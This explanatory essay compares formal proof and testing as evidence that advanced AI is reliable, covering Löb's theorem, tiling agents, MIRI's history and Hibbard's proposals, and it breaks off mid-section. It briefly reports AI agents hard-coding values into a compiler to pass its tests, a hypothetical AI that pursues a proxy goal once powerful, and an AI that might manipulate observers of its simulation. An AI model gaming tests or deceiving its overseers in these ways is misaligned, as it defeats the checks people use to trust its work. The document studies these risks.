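# Formal verification and empirical testing as evidence that advanced AI systems are reliable

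## What proof and testing are, and the three properties in question

Formal verification and empirical testing are the two main ways to gather evidence that a computer system will do what people want. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of the system satisfies a precisely written specification, for every input the specification covers. Empirical testing means running the system on a sample of inputs or situations and inferring from the results how it will behave on others. Engineers rely mostly on tests because proofs have taken so much work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009 and took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to prove correct. AI has since reduced the work required. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger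 scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

It is less clear how well either method works on AI systems themselves. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that an algorithm that takes over socially important work, such as judging mortgage applications, inherits the demands placed on the people who did it before. They want such algorithms to be transparent to inspection, predictable to the people they govern, and robust against manipulation. Whether anyone can show that a system has these properties depends on what a proof and a test each require.

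### What goes into a proof

Before anything can be proved, someone has to write a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. For a function that computes absolute values, "the result is never negative" is an incomplete specification, because a function that always returns zero satisfies it. A fuller specification adds that the result equals the input when the input is zero or more, and otherwise equals the input with its sign reversed.

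A formal proof is about a mathematical model of the system, which describes details such as what each instruction does to the computer's memory and which numbers the machine can hold. Often the model must also cover the system's environment. For the software that drives a printer, this might be the operating system around it. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure as taking a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returning yes or no depending on whether the system satisfies the property. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property.

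Finally, the proof itself has to be checked by a proof checker, or kernel, which is a small program that accepts or rejects each step of a formal proof. Lean and Rocq are two widely used systems built around one. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) puts the size of such a kernel at a few thousand lines, short enough for people to audit completely. The checker rejects invalid steps whatever their origin, so Kleppmann points out that even an AI that often makes things up can search for a proof, trying again whenever the checker rejects an attempt.

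A very large example is the November 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 modules, and that two kernels written independently by other programmers also accepted the full proof. Sutherland also ran a separate comparison to confirm that the theorems in the files matched an agreed statement of what they should be. This step matters because a kernel can establish that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one people had in mind. In software, the same difference between what is specified and what people wanted is called the specification gap.

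### What goes into a test

A tester needs inputs, a way to judge the outputs, and some reason to think the results carry over to untested inputs. Each can go wrong separately.

Blanchard (2020), in *Introduction to C program proof with Frama-C and its WP plugin*, writes that testers pick the inputs they consider representative of real use and often leave out unexpected uses, which are generally the most dangerous.

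Judging a program's outputs is easy when it crashes but harder when it returns a plausible wrong answer. A "logic bug" is a fault in which software violates the unwritten rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. (An "oracle" here is whatever decides whether an output is right.) Faulty code can also pass every test if the tests rest on the same wrong assumption as the code.

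Using test results to predict how a system will handle untested inputs assumes that the tested and untested inputs are alike in the ways that matter. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* describes a case where they were not. AI agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and hard-coded certain values into it so that it would pass its test suite. Passing those tests is therefore poor evidence that the compiler works on other programs. Even without such hard-coding, how much a run of successes shows about untested inputs depends on how the tester sampled the tested ones.

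### One function, checked both ways

The absolute-value function has a fault, even though it takes only two lines of code. It returns the input with its sign reversed if the input is negative, and otherwise returns the input unchanged.

A 32-bit integer can hold the whole numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. There is one more negative number than positive numbers because zero takes up a place. The opposite of the most negative number therefore does not fit, and on ordinary hardware reversing its sign gives the same negative number. The function fails on this one input out of 4,294,967,296.

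Suppose a tester draws a million inputs at random. The chance that the bad one is among them is

$$1 - (1 - 2^{-32})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00023,$$

or about 0.02 per cent. For an even chance of finding the fault the tester would need about three billion random draws. An experienced programmer would of course try the most negative number straight away, but that relies on knowing where faults of this type tend to sit.

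Blanchard tries to prove the same function correct with Frama-C, a tool for verifying C programs. On the first run, the tool proves the whole specification even though the fault is still there. By default, Frama-C does not check for overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the space available, so this first proof assumed that none would occur. With the check switched on, the tool cannot prove that the result of the sign reversal fits. Blanchard then adds a precondition, a requirement on the input, that excludes the most negative number. The proof now succeeds, but whoever calls the function has to keep that number out. A similar tool, in CppVerify's *Your first verified function*, rejects the function when the precondition is missing and gives the integer that causes the failure as a counterexample.

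Blanchard also gives a stranger case, in which a program calls the function with the forbidden number and then calls it again with an unknown one. The tool flags the first call but approves the second, because its assumptions contradict each other after the first call and anything can be proved from a contradiction, so the tool's approval is only as reliable as its assumptions.

This function doesn't need a proof, because a computer that checks a billion inputs a second can test every input in under five seconds. If the method for judging the outputs is correct, the result is as good as a theorem about that machine. But a function that adds two 64-bit integers has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible input combinations, and the same computer would need about $10^{22}$ years to test them all. A proof avoids this problem by covering a whole class of inputs at once, such as "any number below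 zero", instead of going through them one at a time.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier here is any procedure that checks a system and either approves it or does not. It is sound if it never approves a bad system, and complete if it approves every good one. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a verifier can be sound by approving nothing or complete by approving everything. A verifier that approves any absolute-value function that passes a million random tests is complete, because a correct function always passes, but it is badly unsound.

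Proof tools mostly make the opposite trade-off. When a tool fails to find a proof, the property may be false, or the tool may have lacked information or run out of time. Engineers deliberately add to this incompleteness when they model the environment as able to do more than it really can, so as not to miss anything. This works for device drivers, but Seshia and colleagues expect that for a car in rush-hour traffic it would produce so many spurious bug reports that the verification would be useless in practice.

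Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask for soundness when they distinguish trustworthy assurances from hopeful ones, because a trustworthy procedure never classifies an unsafe AI as safe. But a proof tool is sound only with respect to a specification and a model, as the first run on the absolute-value function showed. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from more than 100 conference participants, includes this condition in its definition of formal verification, which it says gives a 100 per cent guarantee "given specified assumptions".

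### Why a neural network differs from a program

A neural network is in effect a very long formula. It takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them using a fixed set of numbers called weights, applies some simple functions, and repeats this through many layers. An automatic process called training adjusts the weights bit by bit until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. To produce a whole answer, a program repeatedly picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks of many steps with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or acting on the web. Agents now usually contain a language model.

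The code that runs a language model can be as short as a few hundred lines. It is ordinary code, so engineers can prove that it multiplies correctly and never reads memory it should not. If the file of weights were replaced with another of the same size, all of those proofs would still hold, even though the system might go from polite to abusive. This is because the system's behaviour lies in billions of learned numbers that nobody wrote to a specification. Verifying a network's code is therefore a different task from verifying its behaviour, and success at one is very weak evidence about the other.

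The weights are still an exact mathematical object, so in principle one can state a theorem about them. The first difficulty is deciding what to prove. Seshia and colleagues ask how one would specify the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects, and they suspect that it may be impossible to write a specification for some components of this kind. They suggest instead specifying that the whole car must keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. That requirement is easy to write down, but proving it also requires a model of the car's surroundings.

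The correctness of traditional software is defined relative to a fixed and known model of the machine, whereas an AI system, especially a robot, acts in surroundings that its designers know only in part. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) identifies this as perhaps the most salient difference between the two. The article suggests verifying that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. This looks more feasible, but it guarantees much less. A car that always brakes for the pedestrians it has detected would pass, no matter how many it fails to detect.

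Narrower properties of the network itself are easier to specify. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) raises the question of whether one can verify a robustness or fairness property of the learned model directly. A fair amount of work addresses robustness. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, describes this work as analysing how slight variations in the input affect a network's outputs, to establish bounds on safe behaviour. However, Song and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing models and methods did not allow strong assurances about the behaviour of the most capable systems.

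Testing has the same difficulty. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments, there are $10^{5000}$ possible inputs of a thousand fragments. Trying the extreme values, as programmers do with ordinary software, does not work either, because nobody knows in advance which inputs are extreme for a given network.

### The three properties

A system is transparent to inspection, or "intelligible" for short, if an inspector can find out why it decides as it does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose algorithm is not given applicants' race and yet approves fewer and fewer black applicants. In a test with ten equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones, but the test does not show why. If the algorithm is a decision tree, a readable chain of yes-or-no questions, an auditor may discover that it uses addresses in poor districts.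 If it is a complicated neural network, finding the reason may be nearly impossible. Proof could help because an explanation often implies a claim about all inputs. For example, "the address plays no part" means that changing the address never changes the decision, and an auditor can try to prove that for every application or test it on a sample. Only a trial with human auditors can show whether they come to understand the algorithm.

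A system is predictable if the people it affects can foresee its behaviour, or at least limits on that behaviour. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this to courts that follow precedent, so that people can write contracts knowing how a judge will read them. With a very capable system, people may be able to foresee only the limits. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its individual moves, but they had good reason to expect that the moves would tend towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use this example to argue for verifying what a system is trying to do. A limit such as the car's minimum distance is well suited to proof, given a description of the world in which the car drives. Tests and observation are needed to find out how often the car brakes unnecessarily and whether the description fits real streets.

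A system resists manipulation if an adversary who searches for inputs that make it fail does not find them. For example, someone may look for a shape that, placed next to a pistol in a suitcase, stops an airport scanner from recognising the pistol. Good average performance is not enough, because an attacker chooses which inputs to send. The absolute-value function fails on only one input in 4.3 billion, but an attacker who knows about that input will send it first. A proof covers every input within its scope, but that scope includes only the manipulations somebody thought to write into the specification. A theorem about small changes to the pixels of an X-ray image does not extend to a new object in the suitcase. People who attack a system to test it can think of the new object, but when they find no failures, the result covers only what they tried in the time they had.

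## Yudkowsky's case for verifying what a system is trying to do

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's idea of verifying a system's aims comes from Yudkowsky's earlier work on AI systems that rewrite their own code. Yudkowsky (2006) set out much of the reasoning in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008. The chapter is about "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it becomes more capable.

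### Chips, long proofs and self-modification

Yudkowsky uses chip design as his model. A manufacturer cannot patch a processor after selling it, and a processor in 2006 could have 155 million transistors, so engineers had good reason to prove the design correct. Neither people nor programs could do this alone then. Theorem-proving programs had to search a space of possible proofs that grows exponentially, and people reading a proof of billions of steps are bound to miss errors. Engineers therefore chose the lemmas, the intermediate results to aim for, and a machine checked every step.

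The attraction of this method is that reliability does not fall as the proof gets longer. Suppose each step of an ordinary written argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error that readers miss. An argument of ten steps then contains such an error about 0.1 per cent of the time, and an argument of 10,000 steps about 63 per cent of the time. With a formal proof the steps are not separate risks. If the axioms are consistent and the checker works, Yudkowsky writes, ten billion steps are as reliable as ten. Yudkowsky had made the same point on a mailing list in 2005, with the caveat that nobody can be certain the axioms are consistent. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) quotes that message. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded.)

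This matters for an AI that improves itself because it might change its own code very many times. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a million changes in a row, none of which may be catastrophic. They contrast this with ordinary action in the world, where an agent whose tactic fails can learn from the failure and try again. If each change independently has a probability $p$ of ruining the system's goals, the chance that the goals survive is

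$$(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

With $p$ at one in a million, this is only about 37 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of survival, $p$ has to be about one in a hundred million. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI that could invent designs as people do and check them as rigorously as a proof checker could reach that level. The calculation assumes that nobody can undo a bad change. If people can inspect the system after every thousand changes and restore an earlier version, they can tolerate a much higher error rate, provided they notice when something goes wrong.

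Yudkowsky doubted that they would notice. The 2008 chapter includes a story, which Yudkowsky warns may be apocryphal, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They had 200 photographs, half of them with tanks. They trained the network on 100, and it classified the other 100 correctly. The Pentagon then tested the network on its own photographs and found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

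An AI's developers could make the same mistake about its goals. Suppose they train it to produce smiling human faces. While it is weaker than they are, it may only be able to get smiles by doing useful things for people, so it passes every test. A far more powerful AI might manufacture tiny pictures of smiles instead. The tests would have covered only the period in which producing smiles and helping people led to the same behaviour. Whether or not the tank story is true, this is a sound objection to using tests from one period to predict behaviour in another. It doesn't show that proof would do better, since someone who wrote "smiling faces" into a specification would make the same error.

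### The argument from unforeseen situations

Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin with ordinary engineering, in which designers plan for particular situations. The engineers of a nuclear reactor think through specific events, such as a valve failing or the core overheating, and design the reactor so that none of them leads to disaster. A toaster's designer plans for bread, so a cloth placed in the toaster may catch fire. A general AI would work across thousands of contexts, including some that no human has yet encountered. Humans can already handle situations their ancestors never faced, such as the vacuum on the Moon.

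This argument is hard to dispute for systems that people use for open-ended work, but people can also give a capable system a narrow job. A model that only sorts invoices will encounter few situations its designers did not foresee, so whether the argument applies depends partly on how people choose to use AI.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that there may be no "local" specification of good behaviour for a general system, meaning no simple rule about the actions themselves. They compare writing such a rule to writing a short description of everything people do to obtain their daily bread. This is plausible for good behaviour as a whole, but some local rules do cover situations nobody foresaw. A rule that a robot arm must stop when anything touches it can be written without listing the things that might touch it. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal in every position, including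 the great majority that no one has seen. A programmer could prove that a chess program makes only legal moves without knowing whether it plays well. So local rules can exclude particular harms, and the case for verifying a system's aims concerns whatever those rules leave out.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky would cover the rest by defining good behaviour by its consequences, for instance as actions that do not result in harm to humans. Such a definition can only be built into a system that predicts consequences. A toaster cannot predict the results of toasting, so nobody can design it to avoid harmful results in general.

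Yudkowsky cites Deep Blue as evidence that people can trust an AI system without foreseeing its actions. Its programmers could not store a good move for every chess position because there are far too many. Even if they had, the program would have played no better than they did, and they were not world champions. To build a stronger player, they had to give up the ability to predict its moves.

The example shows that we can know a system's aim without knowing its actions, but it is weaker as support for formal verification. Deep Blue could seldom search to the end of a game, so it looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula for things like material and king safety. A proof about its code could therefore have established that it looked for high-scoring positions, but its programmers had to learn from actual games whether high scores led to wins.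 Deep Blue was searching for high-scoring positions both when it lost its 1996 match against Kasparov and when it won the 1997 rematch. Yudkowsky and colleagues similarly write that nobody can tell from inspecting Deep Blue that it will beat Kasparov, although an inspection might reveal that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore conclude that people must verify what a general system is trying to do, because they cannot verify that it will behave safely in every context. They admit that this puts the engineer in an awkward position, like promising that an aeroplane is very safe without knowing whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. They find it hard to see what other guarantee a general intelligence could have. But if local rules can exclude some harms, people have other, partial guarantees, and a proof about the system's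 aims is one kind of evidence among several.

### Writing "trying" into a specification

To prove that a system is trying to do something, one needs an exact definition of trying. Yudkowsky and colleagues ask only for a guarantee about what the agent is trying to do "given its knowledge", so that a mistaken belief about the world would not count against it. The standard theory of rational choice offers a way to write this down. Let $U(o)$ be a number, called the utility, that measures how good an outcome $o$ is. Let $P(o \mid h, a)$ be the probability the system assigns to that outcome if it takes action $a$ after a history of observations $h$. The specification is then that after every history the system chooses

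$$a^{*}(h) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid h, a)\, U(o),$$

the action with the highest expected utility. If a program contains separate parts for $P$, for $U$ and for the search over actions, this is a definite mathematical claim about the program. Code runs on a chip that is almost perfectly deterministic, which is why Yudkowsky and colleagues think strong guarantees about motivation may be possible even when guarantees about outcomes are not. The theorem would still be conditional. If the transistors work as intended, the program always tries to bring about outcomes with high $U$.

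$U$ is the hardest part to supply. The rules of chess define winning exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of "not harmful to humans". Yudkowsky and colleagues describe human values as extremely complicated and suggest that an AI might learn them by observing people and asking questions. The theorem would then establish only that the system pursues whatever values it has learned. People would need a different kind of evidence to tell whether those values are the right ones.

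$P$ also poses a problem, because the system's picture of the world changes as it learns. If $U$ counts living people and the system comes to describe the world in terms of particles, something has to determine which arrangements of particles are people. A proof covering the system's whole lifetime has to account for such changes too.

Finally, no real system can compute the maximum exactly. A weaker specification might require the chosen action to come within some margin of the best one, but for most sizeable problems nobody knows the best value, so nobody can check the margin. An ordinary neural network poses a more basic problem, since none of its weights are labelled as a utility function. One can still define its aim as whatever its actions tend to bring about over a range of situations. However, testers can study aims in this sense only on a sample of situations, and looking inside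 the system was meant to avoid that limitation.

### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that if someone solved these problems for one version of an AI, the next version, which the AI itself designs, would usually have the same aims. They give the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and so would probably refuse a pill that would make him want to. Similarly, an AI would usually avoid changing its own goals, provided it can correctly predict what its modifications will do.

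That proviso is demanding. In a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised agent that relies on formal proof to make such predictions. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors that share its basic design, which approve similar successors in turn, like repeated tiles. The Löbian obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

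Let $T$ be a theory, that is, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. An example is Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. Because mathematicians can encode proofs as numbers, a theory that includes arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement "there is a proof of $\varphi$ in $T$". Löb's theorem states that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

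According to the theorem, $T$ can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can already prove $\varphi$, even though it seems harmless to add that whatever $T$ proves is true.

The proof uses three facts about $T$. If $T$ proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. $T$ can also prove this fact about itself. And $T$ can prove that if an implication and its premise are both provable, then so is the conclusion. The proof also needs a sentence $\psi$ that refers to its own provability, which a standard technique of Gödel's supplies. Assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Then $T$ can prove each of the following lines:

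1. $\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$, by the construction of $\psi$.
2. $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box(\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$, because line 1 is provable.
3. $\Box\psi \rightarrow (\Box\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi)$, by applying the fact about implications to line 2.
4. $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$, because $\Box\psi$ implies $\Box\Box\psi$.
5. $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$, from line 4 and the assumption.
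6. $\psi$, because line 5 is what line 1 says is equivalent to $\psi$.
7. $\Box\psi$, because $T$ has just proved $\psi$.
8. $\varphi$, from lines 5 and 7.

If $\varphi$ is a false statement such as $0 = 1$, the theorem shows that a consistent theory cannot prove "if $0 = 1$ is provable in this theory, then $0 = 1$". This amounts to Gödel's result that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency. So no consistent theory of this kind can prove, for every statement, that if the statement is provable in the theory, then it is true.

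### Why the theorem blocks the agent

Suppose an agent has a goal $G$ and performs an action only after proving in $T$ that the action leads to $G$. It is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule and also reasons in $T$. Because the successor is better at finding plans, the agent cannot list the successor's actions in advance, just as Deep Blue's programmers could not list its moves. The agent therefore has to approve the successor based on its design.

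The agent can read the successor's code. From this it can prove that if the successor performs an action $b$, then the successor has found a proof in $T$ that $b$ leads to $G$. In symbols, the agent knows that

$$\text{successor performs } b \;\rightarrow\; \Box(b \rightarrow G).$$

To approve the successor, the agent needs the conclusion without the box, that $b$ leads to $G$. It therefore needs $\Box(b \rightarrow G) \rightarrow (b \rightarrow G)$ for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only for actions where it already proves $b \rightarrow G$. The agent would have to prove separately that every available action, including the disastrous ones, leads to the goal, and if it could do that, it would not need to be careful about successors.

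The successor may be safe. It follows the same rule as the agent, and if the axioms of $T$ are true, every action it takes will lead to $G$. But the agent cannot prove this in $T$. It has the same difficulty relying on an exact copy of itself or on conclusions it will reach tomorrow.

### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

The agent can use a stronger theory than its successor. Starting with $T_0$, we can form $T_1$ by adding, for each statement, the axiom that if $T_0$ proves the statement, then it is true. An agent that reasons in $T_1$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T_0$. Repeating the construction gives $T_2$, $T_3$ and so on. But each successor must use a weaker theory than its parent, so an agent that starts with $T_{100}$ can have at most a hundred generations of descendants, and the last one can't approve anything like itself. The designers can choose a much larger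 starting number, but the AI's mathematics still gets weaker with each generation, even though the AI was meant to improve.

Benja Fallenstein, then a researcher working with MIRI, found an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. Consistency is weaker than truth, because a consistent theory can still prove some false statements. It is enough for goals of the form "this never happens", if one can check at each moment whether the thing has happened. If it did happen, the theory could verify that by calculation, which would contradict its proof that it never would. Consistency is not enough for goals of the form "this eventually happens" without a deadline. An agent built on this idea could approve successors that never delete a certain file, but not, on these grounds alone, successors that will someday finish a task.

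Giving agents too much trust in their successors can also be dangerous. Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, from 2013, concerns an agent that has to press a button at some point but does not mind when. If the agent may assume that whatever its future self proves is true, it can reason that it need not press the button today, because tomorrow it will take only actions that provably lead to someone pressing the button. It reasons the same way every day, so it never presses the button. At every stage the agent has "proved" something false, so a rule of reasoning that allows this is unsound.

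Designers could also keep the part of the system that checks proofs unchanged and let the AI rewrite only the part that suggests actions. The AI would then not have to approve a new standard of proof. The human designers would vouch for the existing one, using whatever mathematics they trust. This limits what the AI can improve, and it does not help if the AI builds separate machines that lack the proof-checking part.

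Another approach replaces proof with probability. An agent that is 99.9 per cent confident in its successor's reasoning does not need to prove that everything the successor proves is true. In another 2013 draft, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others showed that a system of probabilities can describe itself to within any margin of error greater than zero, however small. They proved that such a system exists but did not give a practical way to compute it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before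 it made its observations.

These results depend on assumptions about what the agent knows. The working notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examine an agent that knows only approximately which action its future self will judge best. Any error in that knowledge carries over to the final result without growing. According to the notes, this does not guarantee tiling, because the error must also shrink towards zero as the agent learns, for every self-modification it might consider. The obstacle for agents of this kind is therefore the difficulty of predicting a successor well enough, rather than Löb's theorem.

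Yudkowsky defended the formalism he and Herreshoff had developed as a way to start on a question that nobody had yet stated precisely. Neither presented it as a design for a real AI. They knew that it relied on valid proofs staying valid when the agent learns more. New evidence can lower a probability, so an argument that works for proofs may fail for probabilities. Critics replied that the first general AI could take a huge number of forms, and that people would learn by experiment which one mattered. Yudkowsky thought this underestimated how well ideas carry over from one design to another, as they had over sixty years of AI research. Each side was partly right. Löb's theorem applies to any system that insists on formal proof before it acts, whatever its design, but AI developers went on to build systems that do not work that way.

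### What MIRI claimed for proof

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, wrote an article to correct the impression that MIRI promised "provably friendly" AI. He used examples from cryptography to warn that a system can be insecure despite a proof of its security. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking a certain encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number, but nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system far more easily by tricking its user into decrypting messages of the attacker's choice, which the formal definition of security had not covered. In 2007 cryptographers published a "provably secure" digital signature scheme whose four-page proof contained an error, and in 2009 others showed that the scheme was easy to break.

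A proof checker would probably have caught the error in the 2007 proof, but it would have accepted Rabin's. MIRI concludes that nobody can be completely certain that a specification of friendliness captures everything people care about, or that the reasoning contains no mistakes. It expects friendliness to be much harder to specify correctly than security, because specifying it involves a lot of philosophy.

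The article also examines what Yudkowsky meant by "provable". It suggests that the proofs would probably have been about the AI's internal structure rather than its behaviour in the physical world. A later addition reports several passages that may have caused the confusion, including one from October 2008 in which Yudkowsky wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase. In December 2008 Yudkowsky described provably correct or provably non-catastrophic self-modification as the only way to hit such a narrow target. MIRI also did not expect to verify a whole AI. It mentions the possibility of an AI in several layers, with only the top control layer simple enough for proofs.

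MIRI's summary is that an AI might work if people prove it correct and definitely will not if they don't. The cryptographic cases support the "might", but the article does not show that every unproved system must fail. Its best argument for that claim is the calculation about a million self-modifications, which assumes very many changes and no way to reverse them. Elsewhere in the article, MIRI makes the more modest claim that proofs give more precision than any other method and usefully complement testing.

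### Hibbard's alternative

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that certainty is impossible and suggests estimating and minimizing the probability of failure. Bill Hibbard was a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin and was also affiliated with MIRI. Yudkowsky used the example of smiling faces in his chapter to criticize a proposal Hibbard had made in 2001.

Hibbard proves one theorem about self-modification. An agent will not choose to change how it makes decisions if it exactly maximises expected utility and interacts with the world only through its chosen actions and its observations. Real agents do not meet these conditions, because they can only approximate the maximum and other agents can tamper with their hardware. Their models of the world are also approximate, because they have limited observations and computing power and must start from arbitrary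 assumptions about which worlds are likely. Hibbard adds that physicists have not settled the laws of physics, so no one can strictly prove anything even about the internal state of a physical machine.

Replacing utilities with logical rules does not remove the problem. An AI that must neither kill people nor let anyone else kill them may be unable to follow both rules when one person is about to murder another. If the rule is instead to minimise deaths, the AI is again optimising approximately.

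In Hibbard's design an AI therefore goes through three stages. In the first, it only observes the world and builds a model of it, while simpler and safer systems act in its place. In the second, the designers force it to try certain actions, including improvements to itself, so that it learns what they do. In the third, it may choose its own actions. The designers estimate the errors in its models of the world and of human values, and let it act in the world only when they have enough confidence in both. If the AI cannot prove that a proposed improvement to its code is correct, it can test the new code on a sample of inputs until the probability of error is below a set threshold.

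Hibbard would also test the whole design by letting the AI act in a simulated world based on the model from the first stage. People would then examine many runs side by side, as meteorologists do with an ensemble of weather forecasts. The simulations are meant to show what sort of world the AI would steer towards, and need not predict the future accurately. The AI's goals refer only to the simulated world, and people look at the results only after a run is complete, so the AI has less reason and less opportunity to influence the observers. Hibbard recognises that an AI might still work out that it is in a simulation and try to manipulate them.

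This is closer to ordinary safety engineering, and it produces a number that people can try to reduce. However, it is hard to know whether the number is right. Designers can estimate errors of the kinds they have thought of, but a model that leaves out some important feature of the world may also give a misleading estimate of its own accuracy. The smiling-face AI would pass in any simulation where manufacturing tiny smiles was impossible. Sample tests of each self-modification also let risk accumulate. As calculated earlier, a threshold of one in a million per change gives only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million changes. Hibbard himself considers the proposal complex and therefore likely to contain errors, and he rates the prospects of proving its ethical properties as very low.

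MIRI and Hibbard therefore agreed that nobody would get certainty, but they disagreed about how much of the remaining risk formal proof could remove. That depended on what kind of AI people would build.

### After large neural networks

Yudkowsky's programme relied on people understanding the AI they built. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can predict what an arbitrary program will compute, but explains that engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer only has to determine whether a particular bridge will carry 30 tonnes, not whether any possible structure would. Yudkowsky contrasts this approach with that of early researchers who expected layered neural networks to become intelligent through training, and compares their hopes to alchemy. In one route to catastrophe described in the chapter,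 researchers accumulate working algorithms without deeply understanding how the combined system works, and believe that the result will be friendly.

The leading AI systems are now large neural networks, which people understand far less well than chips or bridges. Proving what such a system is trying to do would require defining its aims in terms of its weights, which nobody has done. Self-improvement also looks different, because developers usually replace a model by training a better one, with no proof that the new model keeps the old one's aims.

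MIRI's work changed over the same period. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky explains that civilisation did not seem to be dealing with AI friendliness on its own, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". The strategy began with gathering people who could map out the theoretical problems in the way, so many of the titles on MIRI's publication list from 2013 to 2017 are about logic, self-reference and decision theory. The list also includes a machine learning title, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) addresses a new form of the problem of aims, in which training might produce a network that pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it for.

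The list has no entries for 2022 or 2023. The seven from 2024 and 2025 concern regulation, the limits of AI evaluations, computing power and international agreements. The word "verify" appears in one of them, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), which is about checking whether governments and companies keep their promises. Another, from 2025, proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

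In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, because it thought technical work on alignment was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in a 2025 book that developers grow modern AI systems rather than design them, and called for an international halt to the race to build superintelligence. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's view in the 2008 chapter that people should not build a powerful AI they did not understand, but he no longer expected MIRI or anyone else to develop the necessary understanding first. Research on tiling continues on a small scale, but Demski and colleagues' 2025 paper is not on MIRI's list.

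## What testing can establish

Large neural networks come out of training without a specification, so most of what we know about their reliability comes from testing them. Engineers who build flight controls and reactor shutdown systems asked decades ago how strongly a run of successful tests supports a claim of reliability. Their arithmetic can also be used for AI, but several of its assumptions don't hold there.

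### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability $p$ on every trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If a tester has seen $n$ trials and no failures, large values of $p$ become hard to believe, because they would make such a clean run very unlikely. The usual cut-off for "very unlikely" is 5 per cent, which gives

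$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, and therefore

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

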